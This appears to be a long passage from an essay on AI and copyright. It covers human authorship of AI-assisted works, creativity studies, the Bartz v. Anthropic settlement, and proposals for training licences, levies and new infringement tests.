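A second Supreme Court rule may help authors. In 1985 the Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed extracts from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. The article had led *Time* to cancel an agreement to publish its own extracts and withhold $12,500. *The Nation* argued that the loss was caused by the facts in its article, which made up most of the piece and which anyone could report. The Court held that once a copyright owner shows a reasonably probable link between the copying and lost revenue, the copier must show that the loss would have happened anyway. Applied to training, the rule would require the developer to prove how well its model could write without copyrighted books. The developer is better placed than authors to test this, because it can train smaller models with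 and without those books and compare the results.

That would leave the question of which developer's model did the damage. Chhabria faulted the authors for not linking the AI books on Amazon to Llama in particular. If the AI titles that took the thriller's buyers came from ten companies' models, each company could blame the other nine. Treating them all as engaged in the same widespread conduct solves this for fair use, where the judge only has to decide whether the copying is excused, but it doesn't settle how much each company should pay.

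The problem is much smaller when a company trains a model on one author's complete works, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. Without those books the model would imitate her noticeably worse, and she could run the same blind test to prove it. For a general model, a class action would let authors add up the losses from all their books and answer the claim that each book contributed nothing. But they would have to persuade a judge that class members such as Sarah Silverman and the thriller writer were harmed in similar enough ways to sue together, and Chhabria expected those two writers' readers to behave quite differently.

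## Deciding whether work made with AI earns copyright

Machine-written books that take buyers from a human author's thriller may not have copyright themselves. Under the human authorship requirement, US copyright protects only expression that a person created, so anyone could reprint a thriller written entirely by a model. But photographers use machines too, and US law has protected photographs since the nineteenth century, so the dispute is over how much a person must contribute when using AI.

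### Oscar Wilde and the camera

In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed 85,000 copies of the portrait without permission. The company argued that a photograph only records what is in front of the camera and so has no author. The Supreme Court ruled for Sarony in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), defining an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin". Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and suggested the expression. The Court didn't decide whether an ordinary snapshot, taken without such choices, would qualify for copyright.

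Both sides in the AI disputes cite Burrow-Giles v. Sarony, the 1884 Supreme Court decision that upheld copyright in Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde. People who create with AI point out that Sarony, like them, didn't draw the image himself. The Copyright Office replies that he decided what the camera would record.

### A machine named as the author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an image generator called the Creativity Machine and applied to register one of its pictures, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the refusal. Judge Millett (2025) wrote the opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

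The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Millett looked at how the rest of the statute uses the word. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a widow or children can inherit some of the author's rights, a transfer needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. She didn't think an author needs every one of these attributes. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote copyrighted books although the law barred them from owning the copyrights. But she reasoned that the provisions make sense together only if authors are people.

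Thaler's best textual argument was that companies count as authors of what their employees write. Millett answered that the statute says an employer is "considered the author", so the employer receives a right that began with a human being. She also rejected his claim that the rule would reduce creativity, because machines "do not respond to economic incentives" and people who create with AI still can. She wrote that Congress can address machines that respond to incentives if someone builds them.

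Millett's narrow decision left open whether the Constitution also requires a human author. She also didn't decide whether Thaler was the author because he built and used the machine, since he had given up that argument before the Copyright Office. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Court can still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

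Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the appeal ruling, endorses the result but predicts it will have little practical effect. That prediction seems right, because hardly anyone who wants a copyright will name a machine as the author when they could name themselves.

### One picture at four levels of work

Suppose an illustrator uses AI to make a picture of a fox reading a newspaper in a railway carriage at night. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) gives the fullest guidance on what she would own. The Office wrote it after receiving more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright.

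Someone who types a single prompt and takes the first picture has no copyright in it, though they may have copyright in the prompt's wording if it is creative enough. The US Copyright Office tested this with Google's Gemini, asking for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini left out the detailed wood specified in the prompt and added details that weren't, including the cat's breed and pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time. The Office concluded that a prompt conveys an idea and the system determines how it is expressed. In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, Gans writes that he didn't know what would come out when he asked for a picture of a copyright official opening a can of worms.

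An artist who rewrites her prompt 600 times and keeps the best result gets no more protection from the Copyright Office than if she had written one prompt. The Office compares each new prompt to rolling the dice again, and it treats her effort as irrelevant under *Feist*, the telephone directory case. Some commenters argued that she resembles a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it matches her idea. Courts have also accepted some accidents. In 1951 an appeals court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the result as his own.

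The law professor Daniel Gervais compared prompting an AI to visiting a gallery, where a visitor who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one hasn't become its author. The comparison fits a person who picks one picture from many better than one who changes her request after seeing each result, since the paintings in a gallery don't change to suit the visitor. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Copyright Office that a prompt detailed enough to reflect a person's own conception should make her the author. The Office accepted that this might become true if the tools gave users more control.

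**Her own sketch.** She draws the fox and the carriage in ink, then asks the model to make the drawing photorealistic. She holds copyright in whatever remains visible of her drawing, such as the fox's outline and the position of the window, but not in the fur or the lamplight that the model added. The Office registered Kris Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma* on these terms. Kashtanova had drawn a masked face with roses growing from the head, and an AI model turned it into a lifelike figure with the same outline and four leaves. But the Office refused to register a photograph that an AI system had repainted in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the photograph wasn't clearly visible in the result.

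An artist might edit a generated picture by repainting a fox's face, adding a second passenger and rewriting the headline. She owns those changes if they are creative enough, and she may own the arrangement of the whole. The U.S. Copyright Office took this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with human text and Midjourney pictures. It protected the words and the author's selection and arrangement of the images, but not the images themselves. Choosing and arranging only two or three elements usually isn't enough. Midjourney also lets users mark part of a picture and regenerate only that part, and the Office thinks enough of these changes could qualify for copyright.

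| How she made the fox picture | What she owns, on the Office's approach | What a rival may take |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | At most the wording of the prompt | The whole picture |
| 600 prompts | At most the wording of the prompts | The whole picture |
| Her own sketch | The lines and layout still visible | The fur, light and texture |
| Heavy editing | Her changes, and perhaps the arrangement | The generated picture underneath |

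In the last two rows, a rival who copied the whole finished picture would infringe, because he would be copying her lines or her edits. In practice, a sketch or a few hours of real editing gets her most of the protection she needs, while six hundred prompts, which might take much longer, get her none.

### Six hundred prompts in court

Jason Allen is suing the U.S. Copyright Office in federal court in Colorado over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney in 2022 that won an award at the Colorado State Fair. According to the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he entered prompts at least 624 times, chose an image, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it. He wouldn't give the Office the prompts, comparing this to explaining a magic trick. The Office was willing to register his own edits if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney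 image. He refused and sued in September 2024.

The Copyright Office relies partly on Midjourney's user guide, which warns that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. It also cites a prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" that produced twelve very different owls. Allen answers that photographers get copyright in lucky shots. The Office accepts that luck doesn't rule out copyright, but argues that the variety among the owls shows how little the prompt determined. Its 2025 report distinguished Jackson Pollock's paintings on similar grounds, because although Pollock couldn't predict every splash, he chose the colours and layers and moved his own arm.

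The Office also compares Allen to an art collector who tells a painter what to paint. Courts have long held that such a client isn't the author, however detailed the instructions. The comparison describes what Allen did reasonably well, but the cases behind it decided which of two people had made a work. When the client lost, the painter or programmer usually had the copyright, whereas if Allen loses, nobody will have it. The judge may still conclude that the statute requires that result, since it protects only works that have an author.

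The law firm McBrayer's case tracker, *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, listed a ruling as expected in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

The ruling may not settle much about newer tools. The Office wrote in a footnote that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025, which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole. An illustrator can now tell a model to turn the fox's head and lower the newspaper, and leave the rest alone. In the 1991 case the Office cites, a man who had a printer assemble his maps could be their author because the printer's work was mechanical and followed his specific directions. The more exactly a model carries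 out instructions, the more the illustrator resembles the man with the maps. The Office's 2025 conclusion was explicitly about the technology of that time and probably needs revisiting.

### Beijing, Tokyo and London

Chinese judges also require a human author, but some have recognized the person who used the AI as that author. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture of a young woman that a man named Li had made with Stable Diffusion. Li had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the results, and the court thought these choices reflected his own intellectual work and personal expression. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture without his permission to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

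The case isn't binding on other Chinese courts. In 2025, a court in Changshu protected an AI picture of a heart-shaped balloon, which the claimant had also edited in Photoshop. But a court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused protection for images of butterfly-shaped chairs, because the claimant couldn't show enough creative choice in how he had made them. The Beijing court later rejected a claimant who had no original records of generating his picture. The Chinese rule is more generous than the American one, but claimants have to prove how they made the work.

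Japan's approach falls somewhere in between. Its 2024 guidelines include the detail of the prompts, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and any later human changes among the factors to consider. The U.S. Copyright Office considers the number of attempts irrelevant.

Since 1988, UK statute has protected works "generated by computer" that have no human author, for 50 years from when they are made. The owner is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". India, Hong Kong and New Zealand have similar provisions. It is unclear whether the person who makes these arrangements is the user who types the prompt or the company that built the model. In a 2006 case about a video game, an English judge held that the game's designer, not the player, had made the arrangements. English courts now also require a work to be its author's own intellectual creation,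 a test that a work without an author can't pass.

In 2021 the British government reviewed its rule protecting works with no human author and kept it, mainly because nobody could say whether it was doing good or harm. The government reopened the question in December 2024, and in a March 2026 report it proposed removing the protection. Removing it would take an act of Parliament. Works that people make with AI's help would stay protected under the ordinary rules.

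### Whether cheap pictures need an exclusive right

A picture that costs a cent doesn't need copyright to recover its cost, but the illustrator also has to recover the cost of her time. If each of her 600 prompts takes three minutes, she spends 30 hours on the fox, worth $900 at $30 an hour. She must sell 90 prints at a $10 profit each to earn that back, while a copier only needs to download the file. This is the same problem as the $40,000 novel, on a smaller scale. The Copyright Office is right that *Feist* makes effort legally irrelevant, but the incentive argument for copyright is largely about recovering the cost of effort.

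Edward Lee made the fullest case for protecting work like Allen's in "Prompting Progress", a 2024 law review article. He argues that when a person's creative choices shape an AI generator's output, that person should count as its author. He also argues that refusing copyright discourages people from creating with a new tool, contrary to copyright's constitutional purpose. He told the Copyright Office, though, that a prompt of one or two words probably wouldn't be enough. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he also filed a brief supporting Allen.

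Lee is right that the people using AI can respond to incentives even though the machine can't, but he lacks evidence that the current rule discourages many of them. AI pictures and books have multiplied without clear protection. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Office that the prospect of copyright in the output drives "very little to no innovation in generative AI". Expensive projects would also rarely go unprotected, because they usually include human work. A film with AI-generated backgrounds has copyright as a whole, though a rival who can separate the backgrounds may reuse them.

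Protection would also cause problems. In 2020 Damien Riehl, a lawyer, and Noah Rubin, a programmer, used a computer to generate some 68 billion short melodies, and released them so that songwriters could use them freely. If such mass output earned copyright, someone else could use it to threaten musicians with lawsuits. A songwriter could answer that she had never heard the melody, but she might have to pay a lawyer to argue this. Judges would also have to decide cases like Lemley's two penguin pictures.

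The Copyright Office adds that a large volume of AI work could crowd out human work, and that protecting AI work would increase that volume. This effect may be small, since AI work has multiplied without protection. But denying protection to AI work does give human artists a modest advantage. A toy company that wants a mascot nobody else can use has a reason to pay an illustrator, because copyright would protect her drawing.

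A few commenters proposed a separate right for AI output with a shorter term than copyright. The shorter term would limit the harm from protecting work that didn't deserve it, but the Copyright Office saw no need for a new right. Britain's experience supports the Office. After more than thirty years of a 50-year right for computer-generated works, the government found no clear evidence that the right had encouraged creativity.

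### Authors who don't mention the machine

All of these rules depend on knowing how somebody made the work. Allen's application didn't mention AI, and the Office found out because his prize had been in the national news. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, and few involve work that has had such publicity. Software can't reliably detect AI use either. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a leading detector missed nearly all the passages from the further-trained models.

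An illustrator who tells the US Copyright Office that an AI model generated her picture gets a registration limited to her own changes. If she doesn't disclose this, she gets a certificate covering the whole picture, and a US court will presume that the facts on it are correct. A court can disregard the registration if she knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse it, but someone has to discover the lie first. Most copyright disputes end before anyone does, because a letter threatening a lawsuit or a complaint to a website is often enough to have a copy taken down.

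The rule therefore partly rewards people for hiding their use of AI. This also weakens the advantage it gives human artists, because the toy company can't be sure that a human made the drawing it paid for.

The Chinese demand for records is a partial answer. A US judge could likewise make a claimant produce drafts, layers and prompts once the defendant has some reason to suspect that a machine did the work. This would burden honest people too, since a novelist who writes by hand and throws away her drafts would have trouble proving that she wrote the book herself. Asking for such records at registration would be excessive, but it seems fair in a lawsuit, where the claimant wants money from someone.

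### Better stories that are more alike

The arguments about protection assume that AI either helps people create or crowds them out. Experiments on writing suggest that AI can improve each person's work while making people's work more alike.

In an early and much-cited study, published in *Science Advances* in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories on topics such as an adventure on the open seas. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the results. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored about 8 percent higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness, meaning roughly whether a publisher could do something with them. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most. But stories by writers who could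 get one AI idea were about 11 percent more similar to one another than unaided stories were.

Doshi and Hauser compared their finding to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers as a group get less variety. The stories were very short, and the writers got ideas from a single model through a fixed prompt, so the result may be due as much to that setup as to AI.

Later work mostly found the same narrowing. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed five brainstorming experiments and found that ideas from people using ChatGPT were less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. When asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine people who used ChatGPT independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

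Two studies suggest that AI need not make people's work more alike. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people a mixture of human and AI ideas before asking for their own. Heavy exposure to AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman (2025) repeated the short-story experiment. Their only change was to have the model generate plots as ten personas with different cultures and tastes. The stories people then wrote were as varied as those of unaided writers. The sameness therefore seems to come largely from everyone asking one model the same thing in the same way, and product designers could reduce it.

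None of these researchers offered copyright to some writers and not others, so their experiments can't measure its effect. An earlier study by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He bears on which parts of a work to protect. People wrote essays with and without a language model, and the essays varied less when the model had been trained on human feedback. The loss of variety came mainly from the sentences the model wrote, while the sentences people wrote stayed as varied as before. For readers who value variety, this is a reason to protect the human sentences and not the machine's, as the Copyright Office does.

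## Choosing a remedy or a new rule

A US judge who rules that a developer infringed copyright can order it to stop, order the destruction of infringing copies, or award money. Owners can claim their actual losses and the infringer's profits, but a novelist can rarely prove how many buyers she lost because a developer copied her book. If she registered her copyright in time, she can instead ask for statutory damages, which require no proof of actual loss and normally run from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing.

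### The pirated library

Anthropic faced a claim for statutory damages over its library of pirated books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* says the company knowingly downloaded 196,640 pirated books, then at least five million copies from the shadow library LibGen and two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that keeping this library was not.

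Anthropic relied on older cases that had excused copying as a step towards something else, such as Accolade's copying of Sega's code. Alsup distinguished them because those companies had started from copies they bought. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), he also reasoned that Anthropic did not put the full texts straight into training and that it kept some books it never trained on. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy and added no new one. According to Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025), Alsup did not decide whether a company could download a pirated book purely to train on it.

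In August 2025, before trial, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

### The price of 482,460 books

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 covered works. That is about 7 percent of the seven million files, partly because the class included only books with a standard book number and a timely US registration. Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,460 gives about $3,109 a work.

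| Amount per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic therefore paid about four times the ordinary minimum and 2 percent of the wilful maximum. Some authors objected that this was too little. Martínez-Olguín answered that they might have won nothing at trial, and that an appeals court might have found a verdict of many billions unconstitutionally large. Congress set the range with much smaller disputes in mind. A per-work penalty that makes sense for someone who pirates three films becomes enormous when a company copies half a million books, and uncertainty about the outcome pushes both sides to settle.

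Owners claimed 449,731 of the works. Bartz class counsel's *Status Report* (2026) put the first instalment at $2,203.56 per claimed work, after legal fees and costs. The lawyers had first asked for $300 million and received $101.6 million. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November 2026. Anthropic still owed $450 million plus interest, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates will add about $930 a work.

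### Whether the money encourages anyone to write

For the $40,000 thriller, $3,109 is worth about 311 sales, before the author and publisher divide it. The money is useful, but it is for a book that already exists. The settlement could encourage new books only if authors expected similar payments, and developers can easily avoid making them.

When the plaintiffs' lawyer defended the $3,000 figure at a hearing, Alsup replied that Anthropic could have bought hard copies for as little as $1 each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. Even at $15 a copy, all 482,460 books would have cost about $7.2 million, or half a percent of the settlement. The thriller's publisher would have earned $10, or nothing if Anthropic had bought a used copy.

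The money isn't a fee for training either. In the agreement, Anthropic states that none of its commercially released models trained on the files from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror. The authors gave up claims about past copying and training, but kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, except where it has a legal duty to preserve them as evidence.

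The settlement mostly punishes Anthropic for how it got its copies. That is worth doing, but it is an odd way to pay authors. Microsoft, which asked first, pays $5,000 a title under its HarperCollins deal, more than Anthropic is paying under the settlement.

The Anthropic settlement also leaves out authors who never registered in the United States, including many foreign ones. Several Italian publishers asked the judge to add books to the list, but she refused. Owners of unlisted books can still sue. Currier (2026) reports in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* that another objector said the list counted one registration as one work even when it covered several books. Registration is a reasonable way to identify half a million owners, but it has little to do with who needs encouragement to write.

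### Undoing the training

Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín held that these requests went beyond the settlement. Such requests might matter more in a case where a court rules that the training itself infringed copyright.

Developers sometimes suggest milder remedies, such as filters that block infringing output or "unlearning", a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither can erase liability. Even if the altered model behaved exactly like one never trained on a particular book, the developer would still have copied that book. Such measures may reduce the penalty, as returning stolen property may for a thief.

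They are right about that if the copying was unlawful. They assume it was and treat fair use as a weak defence, but Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative. Filters and unlearning also matter a great deal to the choice of remedy. Since a 2006 Supreme Court patent case, US judges have generally asked whether money would be enough before ordering anyone to stop. Destroying a general model would take it from millions of people who use it lawfully, to protect books that make up a tiny part of it. When removal works, ordering the developer to remove a memorized novel and pay for past infringement seems to fit copyright's purpose better.

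### Training without a licence

A legislature can avoid some of this litigation by deciding in advance who may train on what. The simplest rule allows training on any lawfully obtained copy. Singapore did roughly this in 2021, and US law would come close if appeals courts adopted Alsup's reasoning. Under this rule, which Goldstein and Salib favour, an author earns at most one sale from each developer. The main risk is that people create less new work. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, summarize an economic model by Yang and Zhang in which generous fair use helps society while training data are abundant and harms it once new human work becomes scarce.

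The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which allow works to be copied for computer analysis under set conditions. Research organizations may copy anything they can lawfully access. Anyone else may do the same unless the owner has reserved the rights, which for online works must be done in a machine-readable form. Nobody has to pay by default, but an owner who opts out can try to sell a licence.

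Opting out is weak protection because copies of a work end up in places the author doesn't control. A novelist can put a notice on her own website but not on a shop's or a fan's. She also can't easily withdraw her work from a model that has already been trained on it. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that builds image datasets, for downloading his photograph from a picture agency's website that banned automated copying in plain English. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that the download was a reproduction but excused it as scientific research. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite the case as a warning to developers to obey machine-readable opt-outs, even though LAION won.

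Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use a work without permission if they don't aim to enjoy, or help others enjoy, the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Reading a novel counts as enjoyment, but calculating which token follows another doesn't. The exception doesn't cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The exception also doesn't cover training a model in order to reproduce the expression of particular works.

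A Japanese developer generally pays only owners who already sell their work as data. Japan's rule works reasonably well for a chatbot that recites novels, but it does little for a novelist who loses readers to new AI novels that copy nothing. This is because the rule depends on the developer's purpose in copying, not on how the product affects her sales.

### Licences and levies

Under individual licensing, the developer pays each owner whose work it uses, and the owner may refuse. This respects authors more than any other rule, but it is slow and expensive. Paying $5,000 for each title in Books3 would cost $983 million, not counting web pages. According to Liang and Lu, the economist Joshua Gans uses an economic model to find that copyright improves outcomes for small AI models with identifiable sources. For large ones trained on the web, he finds the effect ambiguous and suggests letting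 developers train first and later compensate owners who were harmed.

A collective licence replaces thousands of negotiations with one. A collecting society such as GEMA sells permission for its whole catalogue and divides the money among its members. A voluntary scheme covers only members, so some legislatures have imposed a compulsory licence, under which anyone may use the works at a set price without the owner's consent. Congress created one for recordings of music in 1909.

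A committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence for AI training in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and would owe royalties once they earned money from the model. A government-appointed committee would set the rate as a share of revenue, and a new central body would collect the money and pay owners. Developers and owners wouldn't have to negotiate licences, and one publisher's refusal couldn't hold up a project. But the rate-setting committee could easily choose the wrong rate, and a poet who didn't want their work used to train AI couldn't opt out.

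A levy on AI output would charge companies for what their products generate or earn, without anyone having to trace which books the companies copied. Germany has charged a levy on recording equipment since the 1960s to compensate authors for private copying. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, proposes that companies offering generative AI pay a levy to collecting societies, which would spend it on human authors through social and cultural funds. A levy addresses market dilution more directly than a lawsuit can, because nobody has to prove whose book made a competing thriller possible. But it would also apply when a novelist uses AI to draft her book, and it may pay people whose work no model used.

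The rules suit different views of what copyright is for.

| Rule | More works for the public | Incentives for human authors | Spread of knowledge and technology | The author's due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | Good while people keep writing | Poor | Very good | Poor |
| EU opt-out | Fair | Fair for owners whose refusal leads to a sale | Good, with gaps where publishers refuse | Consent, for those who know how to refuse |
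| Japan's rule | Good while people keep writing | Some protection for existing data markets | Very good | Poor |
| Individual licences | Poor if few developers can buy | Good for works that developers want | Poor | Consent and payment |
| Compulsory licence | Good | Depends on the rate | Good | Payment without consent |
| Output levy | Good at a low rate | Good, since it grows with AI sales | Fair, since tools cost more | Payment to authors as a group, without consent |

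A levy or a compulsory licence looks best if the goal is to have both cheap AI tools and working novelists. Letting authors refuse the use of their work means accepting either the costs of individual licensing or the gaps in an opt-out.

### A market with one large buyer

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) challenges the expectation among supporters of individual licensing that a fair price will emerge once authors have a right to sell. The challenge applies even where contracts cost nothing to arrange. In the paper's model, an AI firm with the power to set prices moves first, and creators then decide how much effort to put into their work, knowing what the firm will pay.

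A simplified example with invented numbers shows why creators do too little. Suppose an author can improve a reference book in ten steps. The first costs her $1,000 of work, the second $2,000, and so on up to $10,000. Each step is worth $10,000 to the firm paying her, so none costs more than it is worth. If the firm pays $10,000 a step, she takes all ten, but the firm makes no profit. If it pays $5,000, she stops after the fifth step, and the firm makes $25,000. Paying $6,000 would get it six steps but a profit of only $24,000. So the firm pays $5,000, and the author makes only half the worthwhile improvements.

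Dai and colleagues then let creators' works overlap, so that buying one book gives the firm part of what it would learn from others. The overlap changes who bears the shortfall but doesn't increase the total. Because the firm prefers representative data, it underpays the most original creators most, compared with what would be best for society. Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. It runs against the usual expectation that scarcity raises prices.

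In a version of the model that runs over time, creators also use the AI in their own work. The better the AI gets, the more they rely on it and the more alike their works become. The firm then trains the AI on those works and it gets worse, even though people keep supplying new material. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision. Doshi and Hauser's story experiment gives some support to the idea that AI users' work becomes more alike, but the more varied stories in Wan and Kalman's study suggest that the decline isn't inevitable.

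The underpayment depends on the firm's power as a buyer. A novelist can license the same book to several developers, and if they compete for it, the price should rise. Readers also still matter more than developers to most novelists. If a novelist expects a thriller to earn $50,000 from readers and $5,000 from Microsoft, the income from readers will motivate most of the effort. The underpayment the model predicts is more worrying for work whose main buyers may soon be AI developers, such as answers to programming questions.

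Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together and divides the money according to how much each adds. Suppose two nearly identical thrillers are worth $60 to a model, together or separately, and an unusual third adds $40. A test that removed one book at a time would give the two similar thrillers' authors nothing, because the model would lose no value without either book. Averaging each book's contribution over every order in which the books could be added gives those two authors $30 each and the third $40. Dai and colleagues use weights inspired by a related method, the Aumann–Shapley value, and pay each creator a fixed sum plus an amount that rises with effort.

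The scheme works in the theoretical model because the intermediary has full information, including about creators' effort. A real intermediary would have to guess how hard a poet worked and how much her poems improved an AI model with billions of weights. Dai and colleagues accept that their proposal is a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

### Works an output could not do without

Liang and Lu propose a new test of infringement, under which an AI output infringes a work if the system could not have generated it without that work in its training data. A model's imitation of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* might infringe under this test although it copies none of his sentences.

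They represent each work as a point in a space of possible works, and a generator as anything that turns a collection of points into a larger one. They assume that a generator can reproduce the works it is given, that giving it more works never shrinks the range of what it can produce, and that running it again on its own output adds nothing.

One of their examples is a generator that can produce any blend of existing works. Suppose four thrillers differ only in violence, rated 1, 4, 6 and 9. The generator can write anything from 1 to 9. Without the least violent book it could reach only 4 to 9, so any output between 1 and 4 depends on that book and infringes it. Outputs between 6 and 9 likewise depend on the most violent book and infringe it. The generator is free to produce only outputs from 4 to 6, a quarter of its range.

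If two more thrillers appear at 2 and 8, the free stretch grows to 2 through 8, or three-quarters of the range. If the next book is unlike any before it and is rated 40, the range extends to 40. But everything above 9 depends on that one book, so the free stretch is only 2 through 9, or 7 of the range's 39 points.

In the main result, if very unusual works are exponentially rare, the share of outputs that infringe on nobody approaches 100 percent as the collection grows. If unusual works keep turning up, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, part of the range of outputs may always depend on single works. So the test would protect pioneers and, in time, hardly anyone else. This is nearly the reverse of the originality penalty, because the original author has the best claim.

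It has drawbacks as a legal rule. In the example, the writers whose books are at 4 and 6 can never win, even against an output identical to their own book, because the generator could reach the same point by blending the others. Courts would need to keep the ordinary similarity test for such copies. Removing one work at a time also hurts prolific authors, since a model trained without *The Road* might still learn McCarthy's style from his other novels. Removing everything he wrote would fix this but bring the law much closer to letting authors own a style. Applying the rule also requires retraining the model without a given book or estimating what it would do.

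Liang and Lu's test is for deciding which outputs infringe, and it doesn't set a price. A collective licence or levy doesn't require tracing outputs to particular books, but it needs some other measure for dividing the money.

### Sharing $100 million

A levy of 2 percent on $5 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million. Suppose the fund covers 200,000 books:

- 1,000 bestsellers, each with 50,000 sales or library loans a year
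- 49,000 ordinary books, including the thriller, each with 1,000
- 150,000 titles that someone produced quickly and cheaply, with a million sales or loans among them

The fund could pay every title the same amount, as the *Bartz* settlement does. It could pay by use, which works out at $1 per sale or loan. Or it could pay by use up to a cap of $10,000 a title and divide the money saved among the other titles.

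| | Equal share per title | By use | By use, capped at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bestseller | $500 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Each ordinary book | $500 | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Each cheap title | $500 | About $7 | $12 |
| All the cheap titles together | $75 million | $1 million | $1.8 million |

An equal share rewards whoever publishes the most titles. Someone could use a model to release a hundred short books and collect $50,000, and a novelist would earn more by splitting a long novel into three. Paying by use avoids that but sends half the money to books that sold well anyway. The cap seems the best of the three for encouraging new work. Britain's Public Lending Right scheme, which pays authors for library loans, similarly limits each author to £6,600 a year.

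Even the capped payment of $1,800 equals only 180 of the 4,000 sales the thriller needs to break even. It would rescue a book that fell just short of that number, but not one that had lost a quarter of its buyers. A fund would need a much higher levy to replace lost income on that scale.

"Use" here means use by readers, because nobody can yet reliably measure how much one book contributes to a general model. This measure is acceptable if the aim is to keep people writing what the public reads. It is harder to defend as a basis for paying for training, since a dull but accurate manual may contribute more to a model than a bestseller does.

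### Small developers

The Justice Department and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are right that large upfront fees would favour the biggest AI companies. A startup can't spend $983 million on the books in Books3, and a rich rival could make matters worse by buying exclusive rights.

But this objection applies much less to a fee based on revenue. At 2 percent, a startup with $10 million in revenue would owe $200,000, and one with no revenue would owe nothing. Congress faced a similar problem in 1909. The Aeolian Company, which made player pianos, had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers, and other makers feared a monopoly. Congress gave composers the right to payment, but once a song's owner had allowed one recording, any manufacturer could use the song for two cents a copy.

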